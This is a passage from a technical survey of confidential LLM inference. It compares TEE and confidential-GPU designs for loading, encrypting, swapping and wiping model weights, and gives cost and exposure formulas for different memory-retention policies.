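The two teams disagree partly because they measured different speeds for contiguous allocation. Wu and colleagues' figure corresponds to about 1.2 GB per second, which is slower than their storage could deliver the weights, so the model had to wait for memory. The TZ-LLM team reached 3.8 GB per second with four CPU threads, which was faster than its storage, so it could allocate most of the memory while reading the weights. Wu and colleagues also found that both methods started a model about equally fast when memory was mostly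 free.

Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.46% for other programs, close to the TZ-LLM team's figure, but FlexServe switches off the additional translation when no one has used the model for a while. The TZ-LLM team had already identified a drawback of this approach. Memory is unprotected without the translation, so the system must first clear any weights from it. A phone therefore cannot keep the weights ready in memory while sparing its apps the slowdown. Wu and colleagues do not explain how FlexServe handles weights that are still in memory when it switches the translation off.

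FlexServe's more important advantage is that the phone's operating system can ask for memory back in small amounts. The secure world chooses which pages to give up, starting with weights, which it only has to zero, and then KV caches, which it encrypts and writes to storage before zeroing. The operating system can assign the pages to an app immediately. If the app tries to use a page before it has been cleared, the hypervisor makes the app wait. When the operating system requested 128 MB, this reduced its wait from 75 to 3 milliseconds.

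Wu and colleagues found that, without such cooperation, permanently reserving 8 GB for the model reduced a database program's throughput by 43%. Releasing the memory after every answer made TTFT 2.54 times as long for Llama-3.1-8B. With FlexServe, other programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance, and the model answered faster than under any fixed policy the researchers tested.

In tests, FlexServe's time to first token was on average 2.44 times shorter than that of a version that used contiguous memory, overlapping steps and the NPU. That version resembles TZ-LLM, but the tests did not include TZ-LLM itself. FlexServe's advantage should be greatest on a phone that has little free memory and switches between several models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences, describes SmartZone, another TrustZone system that allocates secure memory on demand.

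### Swapping models on a confidential GPU

A company that offers many models, most of them rarely used, may not want to give each its own GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 that served three models but held only one at a time, switching models to handle requests for another. The models took up 16, 17 and 27 GB. Each answer was 50 tokens long, and each request had a deadline of 40, 60 or 80 seconds.

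| | Confidential mode | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Requests finished within 40 s | 50% | 70% |
| Requests finished within 60 s | 70% | 85% |
| Requests finished within 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Almost all of this loss came from loading the weights over the encrypted PCIe link. Once a model was loaded, the GPU answered requests equally fast in both modes. Unloading took at most 0.01 seconds in either mode, but this doesn't show whether the GPU had overwritten the old weights by then.

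An operator with only these three models could have avoided swapping, because together they take up 60 GB and an 80 GB H100 could hold them all with some room left for KV caches. The results apply to services with more or larger models, and to requests that can wait. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests.

Better loading software could make switching much cheaper. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, into a confidential B300 with five versions of the loader:

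| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s |
| The same with eight threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster public loader | 36.3 s |
| With eight reusable GPU contexts | 20.0 s |
| With the contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

A context is a program's working session on the GPU. In confidential mode, data copies within one context run one at a time, so Yin and Wang spread the weights over eight contexts. Creating the eight contexts takes 5.2 seconds and closing them takes 3.9 seconds, but the loading time for the fastest version includes neither step.

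Yin and Wang attribute the 34-fold difference between the first and last rows to confidential mode, but they measured all five loaders in that mode, and using eight threads would probably help an unprotected server too. Each B300 figure comes from a single run, though the times were almost the same on a second type of GPU. An operator can hardly rotate models at 287 seconds per switch, but 8 seconds may be acceptable for requests with deadlines like those in the 2025 study.

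### Encrypting the next transfer in advance

Some models are too large for the GPU's memory even on their own. OPT-66B, with 66 billion weights, takes up 132 GB. FlexGen, a program for running such models, keeps some layers in host memory and sends them to the GPU when they are needed. On an 80 GB H100, at least 52 GB must cross the PCIe link in every pass.

Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *PipeLLM* that FlexGen moved data at about 56 GB per second without protection but only about 6 GB per second in confidential mode. Moving 52 GB would therefore take almost nine seconds instead of just under one. As a result, FlexGen's throughput fell by 82.8 to 88.2%. vLLM had a similar problem with OPT-30B, which fits on the GPU but leaves little room for KV caches. When many requests arrived, vLLM moved some caches to host memory and back, and performance fell by 33.3 to 52.8%.

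The CPU has to encrypt each layer again for every pass, because the GPU rejects messages with an old counter value and so would reject a saved encrypted copy. The CPU normally starts encrypting only when the program requests the transfer, and the GPU waits while it does.

PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and which counter value the transfer will have, so it can encrypt the data while the GPU is still computing. It can recognize weights and KV caches by their size, since these transfers are usually larger than 128 KB and most others are smaller than 8 KB. Their order is also easy to predict because FlexGen goes through the same layers in every pass and vLLM usually brings back the most recently removed request first.

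A prediction can be wrong about the order, the counter or the data. Suppose the counter is at 1, and PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C with the values 1, 2 and 3. The program then asks for C and A:

1. PipeLLM holds C back, because its value is too high.
2. It sends A with the value 1, and the counter moves to 2.
3. It sends one byte of meaningless data with the value 2, and the counter moves to 3.
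4. It sends C with the value 3 and discards the encrypted copy of B.

This works because the program only needs both blocks to arrive before the next computation, in either order. PipeLLM also chooses slightly high counter values to leave room for small transfers such as users' tokens. If the counter has already passed the predicted value, PipeLLM has to discard the encrypted block and start again. To detect changes to the data, PipeLLM makes the original read-only after encrypting it. Any attempt to write to it then alerts PipeLLM, which encrypts the new version.

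In the example, PipeLLM used the value 2 to encrypt both B and the meaningless byte, which is unsafe in GCM if an attacker can see both results. PipeLLM keeps its predictions in the confidential VM's private memory and copies them to the staging buffer only once the program has requested them, so the host never has access to the encrypted copy of B.

| What the server moves | Loss in confidential mode | Loss with PipeLLM |
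|---|---|---|
| Weights (FlexGen) | 82.8–88.2% | Under 19.6% |
| KV caches of OPT-30B (vLLM) | 33.3–52.8% | 5.2–14.2% |

In a test involving KV caches, Tan and colleagues made every prediction of the order wrong, and vLLM's performance fell by only 8.3% because the GPU had enough other work to do during the additional encryption. FlexGen would probably lose more performance because it uses nearly the full speed of the link to move weights, although its order is also the easiest to predict.

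Much of the remaining loss comes from the link, which carried at most 40 GB per second in confidential mode even when the CPU had encrypted the data in advance. The host can also learn from the meaningless transfers when the server is swapping and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues do not know whether an attacker could use this information.

Yin and Wang argue that the copy channels limit the speed, not the CPU's encryption. They found that using slower encryption instructions reduced bandwidth by only 3.4%. But they ran this test with many contexts already sharing the work, at about 40 GB per second in both directions combined. Encryption could still be the limit for a single context, which is the case PipeLLM improves.

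Future hardware could let the CPU reuse encrypted weights, but Tan and colleagues warn that the host could then recognize repeated data or replay old messages. The danger seems small for weights, because the host can already infer the order of the layers and an old copy of a layer is identical to the current one. The GPU would only have to check that it had received the right layer of the right model. KV caches change, so they would still need fresh encryption.

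Newer GPUs also need to swap less often. The B300 has 288 GB of memory, enough to hold OPT-66B twice. When swapping is still necessary, the weights are stored part of the time in the host's memory modules, which an attacker can reach with an interposer, unlike HBM.

### Protecting only part of the weights

Some designs permanently leave most of the weights outside a small TEE instead of moving them in and out. The simplest of these designs run a few important layers in the TEE and the rest on an ordinary GPU or CPU. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists several designs that divide a model or its work in ways like this.

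Protecting only some layers saves memory, but anyone who controls the device can read the exposed ones. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker may also be able to reconstruct much of the protected part from the public weights. *TZ-LLM* cites this attack as a reason for protecting the whole model.

Later designs scramble the exposed weights so that they are useless without a key in the TEE. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, explain how one of them, TransLinkGuard, works. Let W be a table of weights, a the numbers to multiply by it, and ρ a secret reordering. The GPU stores only the reordered weights, ρᵀW. The TEE adds a random mask m to a, reorders the result and sends it to the GPU:

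GPU: (a + m)ρ × ρᵀW = aW + mW

TEE: (aW + mW) − mW = aW

The two reorderings cancel out, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the mask. But calculating mW for a new mask takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE wanted to avoid. Practical versions therefore prepare a small number of masks, m₁ to m_K, together with their products, and combine them in random proportions:

m = α₁m₁ + … + α_K m_K

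mW = α₁(m₁W) + … + α_K(m_K W)

The second line needs only a few additions and multiplications by single numbers. But every mask is now a mixture of the same K vectors, so it is much less random than it looks. An attacker who controls the GPU can record many masked values, work out which mixtures are possible, and use them to find the secret reordering and then the weights.

Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about 6 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over 3 hours. They report that the attack also works on models with up to 405 billion weights. The attack works even if the TEE is flawless, so better hardware would not prevent it.

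The same shortcut weakens checks on the GPU's results. Two designs, Soter and TSQP, mix test inputs with real ones and compare the GPU's outputs for the test inputs with known results. Soter builds its test inputs from ten stored examples, so an attacker can learn to recognize them, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

Fresh masks would prevent these attacks but remove most of the speed advantage. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues instead try to reduce the work by letting scrambled values pass through several layers before they return to the TEE. They report speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier schemes and describe the security as robust. Given how the earlier schemes failed, a model owner should wait for others to try to break SLIM before relying on it.

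Scrambling the weights may also leave users' inputs exposed. In TransLinkGuard, the GPU computes the attention queries, keys and values unscrambled, so whoever controls the GPU can read the KV cache. This matters little on a phone, where the user owns the device, but it makes the design unsuitable for hiding prompts from a cloud operator.

Partial protection is most tempting on microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors and machines, because they may have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) object in *VECODI* that dividing a model still puts a whole inference program into the TEE, where a bug could endanger the device's other secrets. They instead leave the program and the model in normal memory and use a small piece of trusted code to block the rest of the system from accessing them. This protects the whole model, as in FlexServe,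 without having to fit it into the TEE.

On the test board, this added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to the running time and reduced the trusted code by 95.64% compared with earlier TEE designs. The model's owner can also limit how many queries a customer may run, which makes it harder to copy the model through its answers.

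## Comparing the costs of memory policies

An operator can keep decrypted weights in memory all the time, remove them after every answer, or do something in between. The choice affects how long users wait, how much memory other programs can use, and how often an intruder would find the weights in readable form.

### A formula for the added time

Some of the work happens once per load and the rest happens for every query. Let T be the time that loading and protection add to an average query:

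T = L / N + Q

L = W/b + W/d + P × u

Q = X/d + Y/d + M × u + K/z

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Time to load the weights once | 13–20 s |
| N | Queries served per load | Depends on the policy |
| Q | Time that protection adds to each query | 0.12 ms |
| W | Size of the weights | 16.06 GB |
| b | Speed at which encrypted weights reach the accelerator | 25.3 GB/s |
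| d | Speed of encryption and decryption | 1.6–6.1 GB/s |
| P | Pages of weights to lock | 3.92 million |
| u | Time to map or unmap one page | 2.47 µs |
| X | Size of the input, as token numbers | 8 KB |
| Y | Size of the output, as token numbers | 2 KB |
| M | Mapping changes for the input and output | 6 |
| K | KV cache to clear after the query | 328 MB |
| z | Speed of clearing | 3,350 GB/s |

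The example is Llama-3-8B with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. The values of d and u come from Ascend-CC, and z is the memory bandwidth of an H100. The value of b is the speed at which a GPU read ordinary host memory in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), which did not use confidential mode. The results are calculated, not measured, and no single machine has all of these speeds.

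Transfer takes 0.6 seconds of L, decryption 2.6 to 10.0 seconds, and locking 9.7 seconds. With 2 MB pages, locking would take almost no time and L would fall to between 3.3 and 10.7 seconds. Clearing the KV cache accounts for most of Q.

The output term can be much larger. In Ascend-CC, the NPU returns an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary after each pass. Only the user has the key, so the user's device has to pick the token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so at two bytes per score each pass returns 257 KB, spread over 63 pages. Encrypting the scores and changing the mappings would take 0.35 to 0.47 ms per token, or about 0.2 seconds for the whole answer. An accelerator that picks the token itself avoids nearly all of this overhead.

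The formula also leaves out the time to start the serving software. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts* lists stages such as starting the process, compiling the model, measuring the memory available for the KV cache, and recording CUDA graphs. The formula's result is lower than the 26 seconds that Dhar and colleagues measured on Ascend-CC, partly because their NPU does not support bfloat16 and must convert the weights to another format.

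### Four policies for 16 GB of weights

The table applies the formula to four policies. The values of N are assumptions.

| Policy | Queries per load | Decryption per query | All loading steps per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt once and keep | 1,000 | 2.6–10 ms | 13–20 ms |
| Unload after an idle period | 50 | 53–200 ms | 0.26–0.41 s |
| Keep half the layers | 1 for the other half | 1.3–5.0 s | 6.5–10.2 s |
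| Decrypt and wipe for every query | 1 | 2.6–10 s | 13–20 s |

Q adds 0.12 ms to each row. If the weights stay in memory, the average loading time per query falls below 0.12 ms after about 110,000 to 170,000 queries. A server that receives one query per second reaches that number within two days.

These averages don't show how unevenly the delay is distributed. With 50 queries per load, one user waits the full 13 to 20 seconds and the other 49 notice no delay.

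The third policy can perform better than the table suggests, because the system can prepare later layers while it computes the first ones, as TZ-LLM does. In FlexServe, the similar system for phones, Wu and colleagues found that keeping some weights and KV caches in memory cut the time to first token by a further 37% on average, after all their other improvements. FlexServe gives more memory to models that the user has called often in the past hour. It gives less to models that usually receive long prompts, because loading can finish during their longer computation.

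Overlapping the steps slows the model's computation, because decryption competes with it for the CPU and memory bandwidth. For a 128-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues found that simultaneous decryption lengthened the computation from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds.

An operator that rotates several models through one GPU can raise N by collecting queries for a model before loading it. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested this on their confidential H100. Waiting for the most efficient batch size gave the highest throughput, but more requests met their deadlines with smaller batches sized to the request arrival rate.

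### How long the weights are readable

Wiping reduces how long the weights are readable each day. The reduction depends mainly on how often people use the model.

Suppose that queries arrive at random times, at an average rate of λ per second, and that the server can answer any number of them at once. Decryption takes D = 10 seconds and an answer takes s = 5 seconds. The server wipes the weights as soon as it has no query left. It then stays empty for an average of 1/λ seconds until the next query arrives. After decryption, it works for an average of (e^(λs) − 1)/λ seconds before it runs out of queries again. The share of time during which the weights are absent is therefore:

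A = (1/λ) / (1/λ + D + (e^(λs) − 1)/λ) = 1 / (λD + e^(λs))

The next table gives the results. The weights count as readable from the start of decryption. If the server never wiped them, they would be readable 24 hours a day in every row.

| Queries per day | Weights readable per day | Loads per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 seconds | 5 |
| 500 | 1.9 hours | 460 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 hours | 3,400 |
| 86,400 (one per second) | 23 hours 51 minutes | 545 |

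On a device that answers five queries a day, wiping reduces the exposure by a factor of more than 1,000. On a server that receives one query per second, wiping removes only nine minutes of exposure a day, in intervals of about one second each. The server also has to load the weights 545 times a day, and each load delays the query that triggered it and about ten others that arrive in the meantime. Many commercial servers are far busier and would almost never be idle.

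If queries arrive at random, A is also the share of queries that trigger a load. At 10,000 queries a day, for example, the weights are absent 34% of the time, so 34% of queries must wait for them to load. An operator therefore cannot reduce the exposure without making a matching share of users wait.

Exposure time is only a rough measure of risk. It matters most when the attacker's opportunity comes at a random moment, such as during a brief intrusion or a crash that writes memory to disk. An attacker who stays on the machine can wait for the next query, and one who has stolen an unlocked phone can type a prompt to make it load the model. A current PCIe link could transfer all 16 GB in a quarter of a second, so a single answer gives such an attacker enough time.

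Wiping the weights also achieves little if the decryption key stays in the enclave, because an attacker who breaks in can use it to decrypt the weights file. If the system deletes both, it needs the key again for every load, so the key server must always be reachable and an attacker has more chances to exploit a mistake in the key release procedure. On a busy server, these added risks could easily outweigh the nine minutes gained.

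### When to unload an idle model

Apart from security, the reason to unload a model is that someone else can use the hardware. Let g be the price of the accelerator per second and v the value of one second of a user's time. Keeping the model for t idle seconds costs g × t. Reloading it occupies the accelerator for L seconds and makes one user wait for just as long, which costs (g + v) × L. The two are equal when

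t = L × (1 + v/g)

If the accelerator costs $3 an hour and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the break-even time is 11 times L, or 2.4 to 3.7 minutes. This assumes that another customer would pay for the accelerator as soon as it became available. If nobody else wants it, g is effectively zero and unloading never saves money.

Because the operator usually doesn't know when the next query will come, a reasonable rule is to unload after exactly the break-even time. The total cost is then at most twice what it would have been with perfect foresight. In the worst case, the next query arrives just after unloading, so the total includes both the idle time and the reload.

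The choice of loading software can change the break-even time more than the speed of decryption does. On the same confidential GPU, Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model in 8.4 seconds with their fastest loader and 287 seconds with the default one. If loading time is proportional to size, 16 GB would take 2.1 seconds with the fastest loader, for a break-even time of 23 seconds, and 73 seconds with the default, for a break-even time of 13 minutes. Yin and Wang conclude that operators can start and stop confidential GPUs to follow demand only if they use the fast loader. They also advise keeping weights on the GPU wherever possible.

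Keeping a model in a phone's memory leaves less for other apps. On Wu and colleagues' test board, reserving 8 GB for a model cut a database program's throughput by 43%. Reading 8 GB of weights from storage took 3.27 seconds, and decrypting them took 1.32 seconds, which can overlap with the reading. If a second of waiting matters as much as a second of the database's full output, keeping an idle model in memory is better than reloading it for gaps of up to 3.27 / 0.43, or about 8 seconds. This limit applies only while the other program needs the memory.

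Wu and colleagues tested a fixed timer and found that it performed poorly, because neither the phone's operating system nor the secure world had information about the other's needs. FlexServe instead releases weights from memory when memory runs short. This is better for performance than for secrecy, since the weights could stay readable all day on a phone with plenty of free memory. With five separate queries a day, a three-minute timer would limit the exposure to about 16 minutes.

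### Cold, warm and hot starts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SeSeMI*, measured how much time a system saves by keeping its state between queries. SeSeMI is for serverless computing, in which a cloud company starts a customer's program when a request arrives and stops it when demand ends. It runs image-recognition models on CPUs, inside SGX enclaves, and distinguishes three kinds of start:

- In a cold start, the server creates a container and an enclave, attests the enclave, fetches the keys and loads the model.
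- In a warm start, the enclave is already running but has to load the right model.
- In a hot start, the enclave already has the model and the same user's key.

With MobileNet, a 17 MB model, a warm start was up to 11 times as fast as a cold one, and a hot start up to 21 times as fast. These figures exclude the time to create the container. Another test, in which a user tried several copies of the 170 MB model ResNet101 in turn, included that time:

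| State when the request arrived | Time until the answer |
|---|---|
| No container running | 9.4–10.2 s |
| Enclave running with another model | 1.9–3.6 s |
| Model already loaded | About 1.4 s |

Decryption accounts for very little of the cold start, since 170 MB takes only 0.1 seconds even at 1.6 GB per second. For models that used the faster of two inference libraries, creating and attesting the enclave took more than 60% of the time, again without the container. These steps also slow down when many enclaves start together. With 16 starting at once, 256 MB enclaves took an average of 4.06 seconds each to create.

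The formula for L therefore needs an additional fixed term for small models. One compromise for these models would be to wipe the weights and the key but leave the enclave running. This would remove most of the delay and leave nothing worth stealing in the enclave between requests. It would save a smaller share of the time for a 16 GB model, because locking and decryption take much longer.

Hu and colleagues also compared SeSeMI with a version that kept the enclave and the keys but reloaded the model for every request, much like the policy of wiping after every query. They sent 20 to 40 requests per second to eight machines. For DenseNet121, a 44 MB model, the average answer took 3.35 seconds with repeated loading and 0.64 seconds without. For ResNet101, it took 12.54 seconds with repeated loading and 8.28 seconds without. Requests spent much of this time waiting for a free processor, and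 repeated loading kept the processors busy. In a test with MobileNet on one machine, both versions reached about 46 requests per second.

These results support the general reasoning but not the exact figures for Llama-3-8B, which is about 100 to 1,000 times as large and runs on an accelerator.

SeSeMI normally keeps some of a user's state for the next request. Under a stricter setting, it leaves the model loaded but handles one request at a time, deleting the keys and clearing the working buffers after each one.

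| Model | Normal hot start | With strict isolation |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 66 ms | 268 ms |
| DenseNet121 | 389 ms | 588 ms |
| ResNet101 | 983 ms | 1,265 ms |

Strict isolation adds 0.20 to 0.28 seconds, far more than the 0.12 ms that the formula gives for Q. Writing zeros probably accounts for little of that time. The enclave also has to fetch the keys again and rebuild the inference library's buffers, which contain copies of the weights as well as user data. A system that kept the two in separate buffers could clear the user data without rebuilding the weight buffers.

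### Resetting an enclave between users

Clearing buffers removes data but does not repair a program that an attacker has altered. Such tampering is a serious danger on serverless platforms where customers supply their own code. A malicious program could exploit a bug in the software that runs it, stay in the enclave, and steal the next customer's data. Discarding the enclave after every run is safest, but creating a new one often takes longer than running the customer's program.

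Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusable Enclaves for Confidential Serverless Computing*, proposed resetting the enclave instead:

1. Just after launch, the enclave saves a copy of its global variables. The rest of its working memory is still empty, so the copy is small.
2. The customer's program runs. Added checks on its memory accesses stop it from reaching the saved copy, the reset code or the attestation key.
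3. The enclave restores the variables and fills the rest of its working memory with zeros.
4. The next customer can request a signed report showing that the reset took place and which program is now running.

| Working memory (heap) | Launching a new enclave | Resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 16 MiB | 0.38 s | 1.7 ms |
| 256 MiB | 3.10 s | 23.7 ms |
| 1,024 MiB | 16.59 s | 94.9 ms |

Resetting was 159 times as fast on average. Restoring the variables took 0.09 ms, so nearly all the remaining time went into writing zeros, at about 11 GB per second. At that speed, clearing 16 GB in a CPU enclave would take 1.4 seconds, compared with 5 ms in an H100's memory. If launch time kept growing in proportion to enclave size, creating an enclave large enough for Llama-3-8B would take about four minutes.

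The added checks slow down the program itself. Compiled test programs took 20% longer on average, and a search for prime numbers took 1.03 seconds instead of 0.82. With a 256 MiB enclave, resetting saves a little over 3 seconds per run, so a 20% slowdown would cancel out that saving for programs that run for more than about 16 seconds.

Later research, such as *Serverless Functions Made Confidential and Efficient with Split Containers* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2025), has turned from SGX enclaves to confidential VMs. In *Confidential Serverless Computing*, Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025) warn that confidential VMs are still a poor fit for serverless platforms in security, speed and resource use.

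The published reset zeroes everything in working memory, including a language model's weights, which would then have to be loaded again. Zhao and colleagues leave the program code out of the reset because nothing can write to it while the enclave runs. A serving system could treat the weights the same way by making them read-only after decryption and resetting only the memory that a user's query can change. Each user would then get a clean program without the system reloading the weights. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, and a system with an accelerator would also have to reset the accelerator's working memory.
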